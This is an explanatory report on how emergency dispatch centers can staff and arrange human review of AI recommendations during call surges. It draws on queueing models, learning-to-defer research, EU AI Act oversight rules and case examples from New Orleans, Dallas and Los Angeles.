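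F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(s−1)/(s−1)!

F is the combined weight of all the situations in which at least one dispatcher is free, and W is the weight of those in which everyone is busy. If τ (tau) is the average time per case, then

average wait = P(wait) × τ / (s − a)

share waiting longer than t = P(wait) × e^(−(s−a)t/τ)

Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017) explain the mathematics behind the formula in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*. The table applies the formula to the desk, assuming that dispatchers finish the full minute of checking before taking another call.

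| Dispatchers | Utilization | Callers who wait | Average wait | Answered within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 81% | 4.8 minutes | 23% |
| 9 | 83% | 51% | 1 minute | 55% |
| 10 | 75% | 31% | 22 seconds | 75% |
| 11 | 68% | 18% | 9 seconds | 87% |
| 12 | 63% | 10% | 4 seconds | 93% |

The ninth dispatcher shortens the average wait by almost four minutes, and the twelfth by about five seconds.

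If dispatchers accepted every suggestion unread, each case would take two minutes and the load would fall to 5. By the same formula, six dispatchers could then keep the average wait to about 70 seconds, close to what nine achieve with full checks. On the earlier assumptions (an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, and checks that halve the remaining errors every 21 seconds), adding three dispatchers so that every case gets a full check would reduce missed errors from 7.5 an hour to 1. Each extra hour of staff time would therefore prevent about two errors.

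A planner without a calculator can use the square-root rule:

s = a + β√a

The desk needs enough dispatchers to cover the average load, a, plus β√a more for chance variation. The planner chooses a larger β for shorter waits. With a = 7.5 and β = 1, the desk needs 7.5 + 2.7 = 10.2 dispatchers, which rounds up to 11. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compared this rule with exact calculations and found that the two never differed by more than one server, even for small systems.

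The rule also shows why large centers need proportionally fewer spare people. Two separate desks handling 150 cases an hour each would need a total of 22 dispatchers to keep the average wait at 9 seconds. If the desks shared one queue, 20 dispatchers could cut the average wait to 6 seconds, because no dispatcher would sit idle at one desk while callers waited at the other.

### When many calls arrive together

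Erlang C, like the waiting-time formula for the six-dispatcher desk, gives a long-run average for independent calls arriving at a steady rate. Suppose 50 of the hour's 150 calls arrive in the first ten minutes. Ten dispatchers can handle only 33 cases in that time. If all ten were already busy, 17 callers would be waiting at the end of the burst, and the last would wait five minutes. The average wait for the whole hour would be over a minute, compared with the 22 seconds in the table.

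Real bursts can be sharper, with a single fire or accident bringing over 40 calls in less than two minutes. In *Modeling Bursts in the Arrival Process to an Emergency Call Center*, L'Ecuyer, Gustavsson and Olsson (2018) examined six months of calls to Sweden's emergency number and found 984 events that each produced at least five calls. Of these, 155 produced 15 or more, with an average of about 24.

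If 40 calls came in within two minutes to a desk with 11 free dispatchers, someone calling just afterward about a stroke would wait roughly six minutes. The wait would be shorter if dispatchers could quickly recognize which calls were duplicates.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues call the Erlang assumptions unrealistic for emergency centers, where the arrival rate itself is random and some cases take far longer than others. They recommend simulation instead. A center could use its own call records to simulate past storms, varying the number of dispatchers and the length of each check.

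Researchers have also adapted the square-root rule to changing demand. One version calculates the load at a given moment from the cases that arrived earlier and are probably still in progress. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues show that, in a simulation with smoothly rising and falling demand, this version kept the chance of waiting near its target, while a calculation from the current arrival rate alone did not. When cases take three minutes, though, the two calculations differ little. The adapted version also requires a forecast of when calls will come, so it won't help much with an unexpected fire.

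The long-run average can also overstate the wait. If calls came at a steady 150 an hour and eight dispatchers started with no queue, the average wait would take hours to reach 4.8 minutes. In a two-hour storm, the main danger for that desk is a burst of calls, because it has almost no spare capacity to absorb one.

### Cutting staff because AI saves time

Suppose eight dispatchers handled 90 cases an hour, at four minutes each, before their center bought an AI. Utilization was 75% and the average wait was 43 seconds. With the AI, a case takes three minutes, including checking the AI's recommendation, so managers cut two positions. On a quiet night with the same 90 cases an hour, utilization is still 75%, and the average wait rises only to 51 seconds.

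At 150 cases an hour, eight dispatchers with AI would have a utilization of 94%, so they could still check every suggestion. Six have a utilization of 125%, the same as the original eight would have had without AI, because the managers used all the time saved to cut staff and left no extra capacity for storms. When the new desk is overloaded, dispatchers can also easily skip the check and press "accept".

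The mistake is worse if managers leave the check out of the calculation. A supplier might truthfully say that its software halves the time per case from four minutes to two, not counting review. On that figure, four dispatchers could handle 90 cases an hour at 75% utilization. But a full minute of checking per case would raise utilization to 112%, so they couldn't check everything even on a quiet night.

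Checks may also take longer in a storm, when more of the cases are unusual. If a check takes 90 seconds instead of 60, the average wait with ten dispatchers rises from 22 seconds to 100, and eight dispatchers can't keep up.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dispatchers at seven centers in Bavaria had to ask some callers extra questions to identify possible infections. *Analyzing emergency call volume, call durations, and unanswered calls* (Dax, Waibel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median call was 6 to 13 seconds longer than in the same periods of 2019. The centers coped because call numbers fell, and about as many callers as before hung up without an answer. But at 150 cases an hour, an extra 13 seconds on each three-minute case would overload eight dispatchers.

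A center should calculate how many staff it needs from the time a fully checked case takes in bad conditions, then decide how many of them to keep on duty every day.

### Where extra dispatchers can come from

Keeping twelve dispatchers on duty at all times instead of six would take 52,560 extra hours of work a year, or about 29 full-time employees. If surges lasted 100 hours a year, the center would need only 600 of those extra hours. Most centers will therefore have to find help when a surge begins.

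How soon help arrives matters as much as how many people come. If six dispatchers fully check every suggestion for the first hour, 30 cases will be waiting at the end of it. Adding two dispatchers at that point would clear the queue in three hours, while adding four would clear it in 36 minutes. The times in the next table are rough expectations and will vary between centers.

| Source of help | How soon | Main cost | Main risk to careful checking |
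|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-trained colleagues | Seconds to minutes | Their usual work waits | The storm keeps them busy too |
| A neighboring center | Seconds, if calls transfer automatically | Shared systems and agreements | Unfamiliar streets and crews |
| The outgoing shift, on overtime | At once, but only at a shift change | Overtime pay and lost rest | Fatigue |
| On-call staff at home | About an hour | Standby pay | A long queue on arrival |
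| A separate review team | At once, if already on duty | More staff in total | The reviewer didn't hear the call |

Los Angeles relies on cross-trained operators every day. According to the Los Angeles Police Department's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026), operators on the non-emergency line must first answer any 911 calls that are waiting. The department opposes reserving some operators for non-emergency calls, because 911 callers would then wait longer. But a storm fills both queues, so the center may already be using most of its cross-trained operators when it needs more.

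Neighboring centers can help just as fast. In Sweden, an operator elsewhere in the country can take a call if nobody is free at the nearest site, and Bavaria's phone system can also redirect calls to a nearby center. This works best when the surge is local, since a storm that covers a whole region may overload the neighbors too. A borrowed dispatcher may also accept a bad recommendation that a local one would reject, such as a route along a road that always floods. Neither the Swedish nor the Bavarian study compared decision quality on redirected calls.

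Overtime adds people only when shifts overlap. Keeping the outgoing six alongside the incoming six gives the desk twelve dispatchers, but half of them have already worked a full shift. Based on the fatigue estimate from the air traffic simulation, a student who normally resolves 80% of the conflicts the software misses would resolve about 74% when one point more tired than usual on the ten-point scale, and 67% when two points more tired. Airport screeners' detection fell only slightly with longer time at the screen, so it is uncertain how much fatigue would impair dispatchers. Sending the outgoing dispatchers home on time keeps them available for the next day, when the storm may still be going on.

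A separate review team would let dispatchers concentrate on callers, and reviewers would have fewer competing tasks. But it divides the staff into two groups that can't cover for each other. The desk would need 13 people, nine taking calls and four checking suggestions, to do slightly better than the original 12 at answering calls. Each suggestion would also wait about 13 seconds for a reviewer.

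The review would probably take longer than a minute, because the reviewer has to read in the transcript what the dispatcher already heard. Waymo's remote assistants are this kind of team, and they became the bottleneck during the San Francisco blackout. A second reviewer also doesn't guarantee a better check, as the Swedish calls with nurse support showed.

Cross-trained colleagues and automatic transfers to another center seem the best first response, because they can start before a long queue forms. On-call staff and overtime are more useful for a storm that lasts all day. This ranking is based mainly on speed, since nobody knows which kind of extra staff would best protect the catch rate.

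### Vacancies set the limit in advance

New employees can't help with a surge unless the center hired them long before it. In Los Angeles, a recruit takes about a year to fully qualify. The department hired 144 trainees in 2024, and by late October 2025 only 66 of them had qualified. It still had 92 vacancies, after losing 75 people (11.9% of its communications staff) between January and late August.

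The department estimates with an Erlang calculator that it needs 100 operators on 911 calls over a 24-hour day to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds. On the six days for which it published figures, it assigned 24 to 34, not counting non-emergency operators who helped. The estimate uses an average of 332 emergency calls an hour, so even a fully staffed center might fall short in a storm.

More staff coincided with faster answers. On August 4, 2024, 24 operators answered 45% of 8,316 calls within 15 seconds. On the same date a year later, 34 operators answered 65% of 8,152 calls within that time. But on August 14, having one more operator than the year before did not make up for 479 more calls, and the share answered within 15 seconds fell from 47% to 44%.

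Filling vacancies doesn't guarantee that a center meets the target. Atlanta had only six vacancies left in 2025 after hiring 57 people in less than two years, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025). It still answered only 82.73% of calls within 15 seconds.

### What the answering-time targets reward

The target comes from the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), a US professional body. Its *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available* gives the target as 90% of 911 calls answered within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. The Oakland Police Department has a higher goal of 95% within 15 seconds, and UCA, which sets standards for Utah's 911 centers, makes that the minimum. Portland, Oregon, was far below these levels in 2024, when staff answered 48.0% of emergency calls within 20 seconds, according to the City of Portland's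 *Emergency Call Answer Time*.

These targets measure the time until someone answers, so dispatchers who skip the check appear to perform well. At 150 cases an hour, nine dispatchers who spend a minute checking each suggestion answer 55% of calls within 15 seconds. If they stop checking, they answer 95% in that time and meet the target, but they miss every error the AI makes.

A center can also meet the targets despite answering calls late during a surge. Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards* quotes the rule that centers should evaluate answering times at least monthly, using a full month of data. Suppose a center usually receives 90 calls an hour, and a 12-hour storm brings 150 an hour. If it answered every storm call late but 93% of the others on time, it would still have answered 90% of the month's calls on time.

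Utah measures performance against its target over a full year. It excludes abandoned calls, so a caller who gives up after ten minutes doesn't lower the score. Utah also requires a backup plan for events that could disrupt 911 service. But neither the national target nor Utah's limits how many AI recommendations a dispatcher may review in an hour or measures whether dispatchers catch errors when calls are waiting.

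### The EU's human-oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act addresses review more directly by requiring human oversight of AI uses it classifies as high-risk. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of examples, classifies software as high-risk if it judges how urgent an emergency call is or helps decide which responders to send. The same applies to software that picks out life-threatening calls from those still waiting for an answer, even if a person makes the final decision. Software that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk, although a wrong transcript can mislead a dispatcher as badly as a wrong priority.

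*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Suppliers must also enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness doesn't give a dispatcher more time to open the transcript. The article specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must usually verify a match. For emergency calls, it sets no minimum time per case and no limit on cases per reviewer.

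*Article 26* requires organizations that use the software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the organizations remain free to organize their own resources. One could argue that a dispatcher with 24 seconds per check lacks the necessary support, and that oversight that fails in every storm isn't effective while the system is in use. A center could reply that the law leaves staffing to its judgment. Neither article requires a test of how many errors reviewers catch under a heavy workload.

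In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as emergency dispatch. Systems in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030. A public dispatch center that starts using AI in 2027 could therefore have about three years before the duties apply to it.

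The amended law requires the Commission to write guidelines that cover both articles, and these could still explain how much time and staff effective oversight takes. Article 26 also requires users to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. If the logs recorded how many cases were waiting at each decision, a center could use them to help find out whether its dispatchers check less during a surge.

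## How should the queue be arranged when not every case can be checked?

At 150 cases an hour, the six dispatchers have 60 minutes between them each hour for checking AI suggestions. They can spread that time over every case, or spend a minute on each of 60 cases and accept the AI's suggestion on the other 90 unchecked. Checking only some cases works better if the dispatchers can tell which suggestions are likely to be wrong. Removing needless work from the queue helps either way because it gives dispatchers more time to check.

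### A minute for some or 24 seconds for all

On the earlier assumptions, the AI makes 7.5 wrong suggestions an hour, and dispatchers who check every case for 24 seconds miss 3.4 of them. Suppose they instead spend a full minute on each of the 40% of cases ranked riskiest, and these contain 80% of the errors. They then miss 0.8 of the six errors in those cases and all 1.5 in the rest, or 2.3 in total. If the ranking is no better than chance, they miss 4.9, as in the earlier example.

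If the checked cases contain a share q of the errors, the number missed per hour is

7.5 × (1 − q + qe^(−2)) ≈ 7.5 × (1 − 0.865q)

This equals 3.4 when q is about 0.64, so the ranking must put nearly two-thirds of the errors into the top 40% of cases before checking only those cases works better than skimming all of them. This threshold changes if each check begins with the 20-second transcript search described earlier.

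| How dispatchers use the 60 minutes | Errors missed per hour | With a 20-second start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds on every case | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| A minute on 60 cases, which contain 80% of the errors | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| A minute on 60 cases chosen at random | 4.9 | 5.3 |

A center should measure the start-up time first, because it determines whether even random selection beats skimming. The center can do this without knowing how accurate the AI is.

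The table counts every error equally. A better method ranks cases by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. A 2% chance of a missed stroke should come before a 30% chance of a mislabeled noise complaint if missing the stroke is more than 15 times as harmful as mislabeling the complaint.

### Why the AI's confidence may be a poor guide

The easiest ranking to build puts the AI's least confident suggestions first. In the Swedish trial of advice on low-priority patients, the accuracy figures imply that the less confident recommendations made up about 57% of the total and contained about 67% of the errors. If a desk checked 40% of all cases and picked them at random from the less confident group, it would cover about 47% of the errors, well short of the 64% it needs. A finer confidence scale might do better, and other kinds of calls may be easier to rank.

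A surge could make the software's confidence scores less useful. Software without data on which streets are flooded may give the nearest ambulance the highest score even if floodwater blocks the route, and it would repeat that mistake for every caller beyond the flood. If wind makes every recording hard to understand, scores may instead fall for all calls and no longer separate good suggestions from bad ones.

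Some errors look safe because the software lacks the deciding fact. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media platforms, where software decides which posts people should review. Platforms typically send reviewers the posts whose estimated harmfulness is borderline. But a type of post that looks harmless on average can include a few very harmful examples that the software can't distinguish from the rest. Lykouris and Weng therefore rank posts by the expected loss from acting without a review. Calls about falls pose the same problem because most are minor but a few, like the one about the father with the limp arm, involve strokes.

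A dispatch center could rank cases by facts that don't depend on the AI's suggestion, such as the caller's age, a second call from the same address or a route through a flooded district. It would still have to test that ranking on calls from earlier storms.

### Assigning cases when human time is limited

Low confidence doesn't show that a person would do better. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest value of

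μ(x) − λ

Here μ(x) is the chance that a person or AI gets case x right, and λ is a "shadow price" for using some of their limited capacity. Suppose λ is 0.10 for a dispatcher and zero for the AI. On a call in a language the dispatcher barely speaks, the AI is right 50% of the time and the dispatcher 55%. On a call about an unclear fall, the AI is right 80% of the time and the dispatcher 98%. The dispatcher should take the fall, although the AI is more confident about it, because a person raises the chance of getting it right by 18 percentage points, compared with five on the other call.

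Wu and colleagues tested software that learned such a policy as cases arrived. The tasks included medical images, bank records and exam questions, and one test paired a person with an image classifier. The policy consistently made fewer errors than random assignment with the same division of work. But the software received the right answer immediately after each decision, whereas a dispatcher may never find out what was wrong with a patient. Each side's share of the work was also fixed over the long run, which doesn't suit a sudden storm. Assigning cases in batches of 100 reduced errors slightly further. The example desk would take 40 minutes to collect that many, which is acceptable for dishwasher repairs but far too slow for ambulances.

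Lykouris and Weng's rule responds to the queue itself. In simplified form, it sends a case to a reviewer when

w × r × ℓ > Q

where r is the expected loss per period without a review, ℓ is how many periods the decision will matter, Q is the number of similar cases already waiting, and w is a weight that the platform chooses. As the queue grows, a case needs a larger expected loss to join it. A fixed threshold, by contrast, sends too many cases when reviewers are busy and too few when they have time to spare. In simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. However, the model assumes that a reviewer always discovers the truth, so it leaves out the rushed and inattentive checks that make surges dangerous.

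Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a service in which a chatbot tries every request first and passes its failures to a person. The person can keep up only if

Σ λₖ(1 − pₖ)/μₖ ≤ 1

At 150 cases an hour, software would have to settle at least a fifth of the cases alone for the six dispatchers to fully check the rest. Montanari and colleagues' policy learns how often each type of request k arrives (λₖ), the chatbot's best chance of resolving it (pₖ) and how fast a person completes it (μₖ). As it learns, it decides how much to spend on the chatbot, taking account of how many requests are waiting. They tested the policy only in simulation. In their model, the chatbot's failures always reach a person, so it doesn't cover calls that the software wrongly treats as settled.

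Fatigue also complicates how to arrange the queue. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained software to consider how many cases a person has already handled, while keeping that person's share of the work within upper and lower limits. In one of their examples, a simulated expert starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to 95% and then declines toward 50%. The software beat methods that assume constant human accuracy, which shows that software can use a fatigue pattern like this one. However, the researchers simulated the fatigue and allowed no recovery during a session, so their result doesn't establish that dispatchers tire this way.

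In all this research, the person who receives a case decides it more or less independently. A dispatcher usually sees the AI's suggestion first and may follow it, so the gains in dispatch could be smaller.

### Duplicate calls in New Orleans

Merging duplicates frees time without requiring anyone to check less carefully. Suppose 50 of the example desk's 150 calls an hour are repeat reports of car crashes, and software settles 15 of them, or 10% of all calls. If those calls would have taken as long as the others, dispatchers now have 40 seconds to check each remaining case, and the number of errors they miss falls by nearly half, from 3.4 an hour to 1.8.

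New Orleans has used an automated tool to screen 911 calls about known crashes since fall 2023. *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a page from OPCD, the city's 911 agency, describes how it works. The tool answers only when every operator is busy, responders already know about a crash, and a new call comes from within 200 meters of it. It asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the call to the queue for a human. The tool tells callers who say "yes" that 911 knows about the crash and that they may hang up unless they were involved or have more information.

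In Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*, the director, Karl Fasold, says that each crash brings about 20 calls or more, and that most callers who confirm then hang up. Operators don't have to call them back. Governing quotes a co-founder of Carbyne, which supplies the software, as saying that without such a tool, someone reporting a heart attack goes "to the back of the queue".

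The evidence so far comes from the agency and the supplier. Fox News reports that OPCD reviewed every call the tool handled in its first three months and found no mistakes in either direction. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* says that the tool triaged more than 3,500 events in 90 days, cut redundant calls by over 30% among those it triaged, and got distressed callers an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average.

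If the agency's review covered about 3,500 calls, the true error rate could still be roughly one in 1,200 even if the review found no mistakes. Some mistakes would be hard to hear on a recording. A driver who sees a second crash 150 meters from the first may assume that 911 is asking about the crash they saw, say "yes" and hang up. The invitation to stay on the line with more information doesn't help a caller who doesn't realize they have any. A caller in danger who can't speak freely might also say only "yes". TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) quotes a reader with a similar worry about people who pretend to order a pizza.

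People have mistaken separate emergencies for the same one without AI. In Dallas in 2012, a man collapsed from a drug overdose in an apartment complex where paramedics were already treating someone else. Associated Press' *Dallas Man Dies After Mishap Among 9-1-1 Responders* (2012) reports that the second call came 11 minutes after the first and that responders thought both calls were about the same emergency. They had tried to check by asking the first patient about the second caller's number. The friend who made the second call said the call-taker never asked whether the two calls were related. The man was found dead six hours later.

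In 2022, Dallas's software alerted a dispatcher that a call about an apartment fire was close to another incident, and the dispatcher wrongly added the fire call to a nearby medical call. Axios' *Response to Dallas apartment fire delayed by 911 call center error* (2022) reports that heavy call volume had already delayed the transfer to the fire department. A colleague noticed the mistake, and the department assigned a crew six minutes after the call. The fire destroyed 24 apartments.

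Stricter matching can cause the opposite error. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Robert Fray* describes a British case in which a neighbor called about a dialysis patient whose symptoms had worsened. The address differed from the one in earlier calls, so the call assessor didn't realize it was the same patient, even though the name matched. The ambulance went to the dialysis center, which had closed.

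New Orleans limits both risks by asking the caller instead of relying on distance alone, and by keeping the call record. The tool covers only car crashes, so it is far too narrow to handle a whole storm. Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, ruled out using it for other calls until the agency is sure it works.

### One decision for many cases

Separate cases can depend on the same question. During the San Francisco blackout, for instance, one decision about how cars should treat an area without power might have answered many requests. If 100 such requests would each take one minute to check, spending five minutes checking the shared question instead saves 95 minutes.

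Deciding cases together risks spreading one error to all of them. Suppose the AI's suggestion has a 5% chance of being wrong and a one-minute check catches 86% of errors. The average is about 0.7 wrong approvals per hundred cases, whether the reviewer decides them separately or together. Separate decisions would usually produce no wrong approvals or one, while a shared decision produces either none or a hundred. The reviewer should therefore spend some of the saved time on a longer check, then apply the decision to a few cases and check the results before approving the rest.

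Some cases will only appear to fit the batch. A police officer may be directing traffic at one dark junction, or one dishwasher in a recall may need a different part. The software should look for such exceptions and remove them from the batch. This method seems sound in theory, but evidence from live dispatch is lacking.

### Which confirmations to drop

A confirmation is worth the time only if it sometimes changes what happens. Suppose dispatchers take 20 seconds to confirm each suggestion of a certain kind and change one in 500, so that each change takes 2.8 hours of work. At 150 cases an hour, the desk's ordinary 24-second checks catch an error for every 15 minutes of checking. This confirmation is therefore a poor use of time unless the errors it prevents are at least 11 times as harmful as those the ordinary checks catch.

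A lack of changes, like a low override rate, may only show that dispatchers press "accept" without looking, so a center should audit accepted cases before it drops the confirmation step. The audit should include cases from past surges, because a confirmation that rarely matters on a quiet night may matter often during a flood.

The check that most deserves protection is the one made with the caller before help is withdrawn. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Simon Boyd*, a coroner raised the concern that Britain's emergency triage system could allow staff to cancel an ambulance without first discussing it with the person who requested it. That conversation takes time, but the caller may be the only one who knows that the patient has got worse.

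### Priority classes and limits on open cases

Priority classes move the waiting from urgent cases to less urgent ones. Suppose 45 of the 150 cases an hour are urgent and all of them go first. With a full check of every case, the queue still grows by 30 cases an hour. If service times vary randomly, a standard priority-queue formula gives urgent cases an average wait of about 48 seconds. All the growth is in the less urgent cases, and someone who calls with one two hours into the surge waits about 48 minutes.

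If the AI wrongly gives a stroke low priority, the error does much more harm in a surge than on a quiet night. Dispatchers should therefore focus their checks on low-priority suggestions that could hide an emergency, even though they may feel when busy that the urgent cases deserve all their attention.

Broad classes also hide differences between patients. In a report reproduced on InquestIQ, a coroner criticized a system that gave every overdose the same classification and response. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Miles Robinson*, another coroner warned that someone who is alone and having a heart attack might go into cardiac arrest after the call and be unable to phone again. Calling waiting patients back can reveal such changes, but it takes time from the same dispatchers.

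Limiting how many cases each dispatcher has open could also keep dispatchers from slowing down. Emergency nurses reportedly slow down by 17% for each additional patient. If dispatchers do the same, going from two open cases to four would lengthen a three-minute case to about four minutes, and six dispatchers could complete about 90 cases an hour instead of 120.

The period a limit covers also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) caps the number of cases each person gets in each batch, and notes that balancing work over a month differs from balancing it daily. For dispatch, even a daily limit is too loose, because a dispatcher could reach it in two hours of a storm. An hourly limit of ten full checks per dispatcher would match the 60 minutes the example desk has.

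A limit doesn't add capacity. The remaining cases wait in a shared queue, where perhaps no one feels responsible for them, so a supervisor has to watch that queue and be able to exceed the limit in an emergency.

### What happens when nobody answers

A center also has to decide what the software should do if no reviewer responds in time. The best default depends on which mistake is worse and whether someone can reverse it. The software could send an ambulance on an unreviewed high-priority suggestion, since a dispatcher can recall the ambulance, but it shouldn't apply an unreviewed low-priority suggestion just because time ran out. If ambulances are scarce, though, sending them by default may leave none for the next patient.

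A default that is safe for one case can be dangerous when it applies to hundreds at once. For example, a driverless car may stop and wait for advice as a precaution, but when many cars do this in a blackout, they can block fire trucks.

The coroner's report on InquestIQ also describes a default that took effect too late. A British ambulance service required a clinician to review certain calls within 40 minutes. Nobody reviewed one overdose call in time, so the service raised its priority at 22:28. The ambulance crew arrived at 22:47 and found the patient in cardiac arrest.

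A shorter limit could have helped that patient, but automatic upgrades work badly when the whole queue is late. In the priority example, callers in the lower priority class who arrive more than 100 minutes into the surge wait over 40 minutes. If the software upgraded all of them, the urgent class would fill with ordinary cases. Upgrading only those with warning signs would avoid this, but only if the software had recorded the signs.

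Defaults can also fail unnoticed. The *Ombudsman Report* (2016) from Portland, Oregon, found that the city's 911 system had for more than a decade lost information about cell phone callers who hung up or were disconnected while waiting. As a result, operators couldn't follow city policy for those calls, and official figures understated how long callers waited and how many gave up. The fault affected 18,482 calls in 2015, or about 50 a day. A center should test its defaults with a full queue and check that the system keeps the details needed to call people back.

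### Random checks of the cases that pass

If dispatchers check only the cases that software ranks as risky, they never learn how many errors are in the rest, and the software can't learn from those cases either. Lykouris and Weng address this by sending some cases to reviewers for the information they provide, even if the immediate benefit is small. They allow at most one such case to wait at a time, to protect reviewers' time.

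At the example desk, fully checking a random 5% of the 90 unchecked cases would take 4.5 minutes an hour. The desk has time for this, but the checks give little warning during a storm. If the ranking has failed and 5% of the unchecked suggestions are wrong, nine random checks over two hours have only about a one-in-three chance of finding an error. If the ranking works and 1.7% are wrong, the chance is still about one in eight. Finding one error, or none, is therefore weak evidence of whether the ranking has failed.

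The center needs to pool results from several storms or review more of the unchecked cases afterward. Later review comes too late to help the original callers, but it can improve the ranking before the next storm. During a storm, random checks mostly help dispatchers stay in the habit of questioning cases that look safe.

### Should the threshold rise with the load?

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose adjusting review to how busy the operator is. Their example is a submarine sailor who operates combat systems and also reviews an AI's cybersecurity alerts. The proposed software would estimate the sailor's load without heart monitors or eye trackers, using vessel data such as depth, the number of nearby contacts and how often the submarine has maneuvered in the past hour.

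When load is high, the software would raise the threshold for showing low-value alerts. Depending on the risk and the sailor's capacity, it could log an alert without review, ask the sailor to check only the riskiest step, request a full review or send the alert to experts on shore. It would separately estimate the vessel's exposure to attack and lower the threshold when exposure is high, however busy the sailor is. A dispatch center could similarly estimate load from calls waiting and staff on duty, and exposure from flood warnings or the share of recent calls that turned out to be serious.

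Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design with operators. They call its central claim, that data about the environment can predict when human review gets worse, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

The argument for raising the threshold is that people can't check everything in a surge under any rule. Keeping the usual threshold may only produce a longer queue or 24-second checks that miss the important line. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the threshold for a worthwhile check rises as reviewer time becomes scarcer. An explicit rule at least lets managers decide in advance what to skip and record it, instead of leaving each tired dispatcher to decide alone.

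A storm may also make the AI less accurate and its errors more harmful, which is an argument against checking only the riskiest cases. If the error rate doubles, as in the earlier storm example, skimming every case misses 6.7 errors an hour. Checking the riskiest 40% misses 4.6 if those cases still contain 80% of the errors, but 7.2 if they contain only 60%. Dispatchers who skim every case would catch some errors of every kind and might notice a new pattern, such as ambulances heading for flooded roads. If the software hides those cases, dispatchers may not notice the pattern until crews report back.

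Conklin and colleagues recognize part of this danger, warning that handling more alerts automatically could train operators to rubber-stamp the rest. They therefore require a log of every hidden alert and regular forced reviews. They also raise the threshold only for low-value alerts, but this protection depends on the software correctly identifying them. In dispatch, "fall, no serious injury" would look like a low-value alert.

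Raising the threshold for review therefore seems reasonable when a wrong suggestion would do little harm, such as in the order of visits for broken dishwashers. For medical calls, it is hard to justify a higher threshold based on the AI's own priority or confidence, because the mistake that makes a suggestion wrong can also keep it from being reviewed. A center could have separate software search the transcripts for certain facts, such as a fall in an older person or any mention of weakness or confusion, and send those calls to a dispatcher regardless of the threshold. The father's call would then be reviewed even during a storm, as long as the transcript included what his daughter had reported.

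## Can screen design and training keep busy reviewers careful?

Better screens can save reviewers a few seconds per case, but in experiments they have mostly helped people accept correct advice rather than catch wrong advice. Making people think before they accept advice can help them catch more errors, but it takes time, and at 150 cases an hour the six-dispatcher desk has only 24 seconds per case for checking. Training uses no time during the surge, but researchers have barely tested it for surges.

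### Showing the reasons behind the advice

Suppose the screen listed the facts behind "fall, low priority": an older man, a kitchen floor, no bleeding. A dispatcher who had heard the daughter mention the limp arm might notice that it was missing from the list. Listing these facts is an example of transparency, the term researchers use for showing how an automated aid produced its advice and what it predicts will happen.

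A group at the University of Western Australia has tested transparency in several experiments on uncrewed vehicles. Participants choose which of two vehicles to send on a mission, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of being seen. Rain and other hazards on the route change these figures. An aid recommends one vehicle, and its recommendation is wrong when it leaves out a hazard or miscalculates the hazard's effect. The most transparent display marks every hazard the aid included, so participants can spot an omitted one by its missing symbol.

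Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people either this display or a less detailed one. The fuller display cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. It also made people less likely to reject correct advice from the less reliable of two aids. But when the aid was 90% reliable, people caught 65% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the other. When the aid was 65% reliable, people with the fuller display caught 76%. They probably examined the display less closely when the aid was more reliable.

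Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found much the same with 131 students. With more transparency, students accepted about 91% of correct advice, up from 86%, and decided about a second faster, but the share of wrong advice they caught stayed near 73%. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined six of the group's experiments. Transparency made people better at telling correct advice from wrong, but only because they accepted more of the correct advice.

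At 150 cases an hour, saving 1 to 4.5 seconds per case would free 2.5 to 11 minutes of staff time an hour. If dispatchers used those 11 minutes for checking, they would miss 2.9 errors an hour instead of 3.4. However, the people in these two experiments had no second task, and nobody was waiting for them to finish.

When Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, cut the time for each decision from 25 seconds to 12, people used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. Transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit, and the 2025 paper reports that it doesn't offset the harm from a second task either. A dispatcher with a transparent screen might therefore do better in a storm than one without it, but still worse than on a quiet night. *The benefits of automation transparency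 are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that transparency helped only people who were better at controlling their attention. A surge might reduce the benefit for everyone, although that experiment compared people rather than workloads.

In the 2025 experiments, making the reasons optional led to no more accurate decisions than a fixed display. Participants who had the choice opened the fuller display on only about 41% of missions, and in the second experiment 21 of 88 never opened it. A dispatch screen should therefore show the key line of the transcript without requiring a click.

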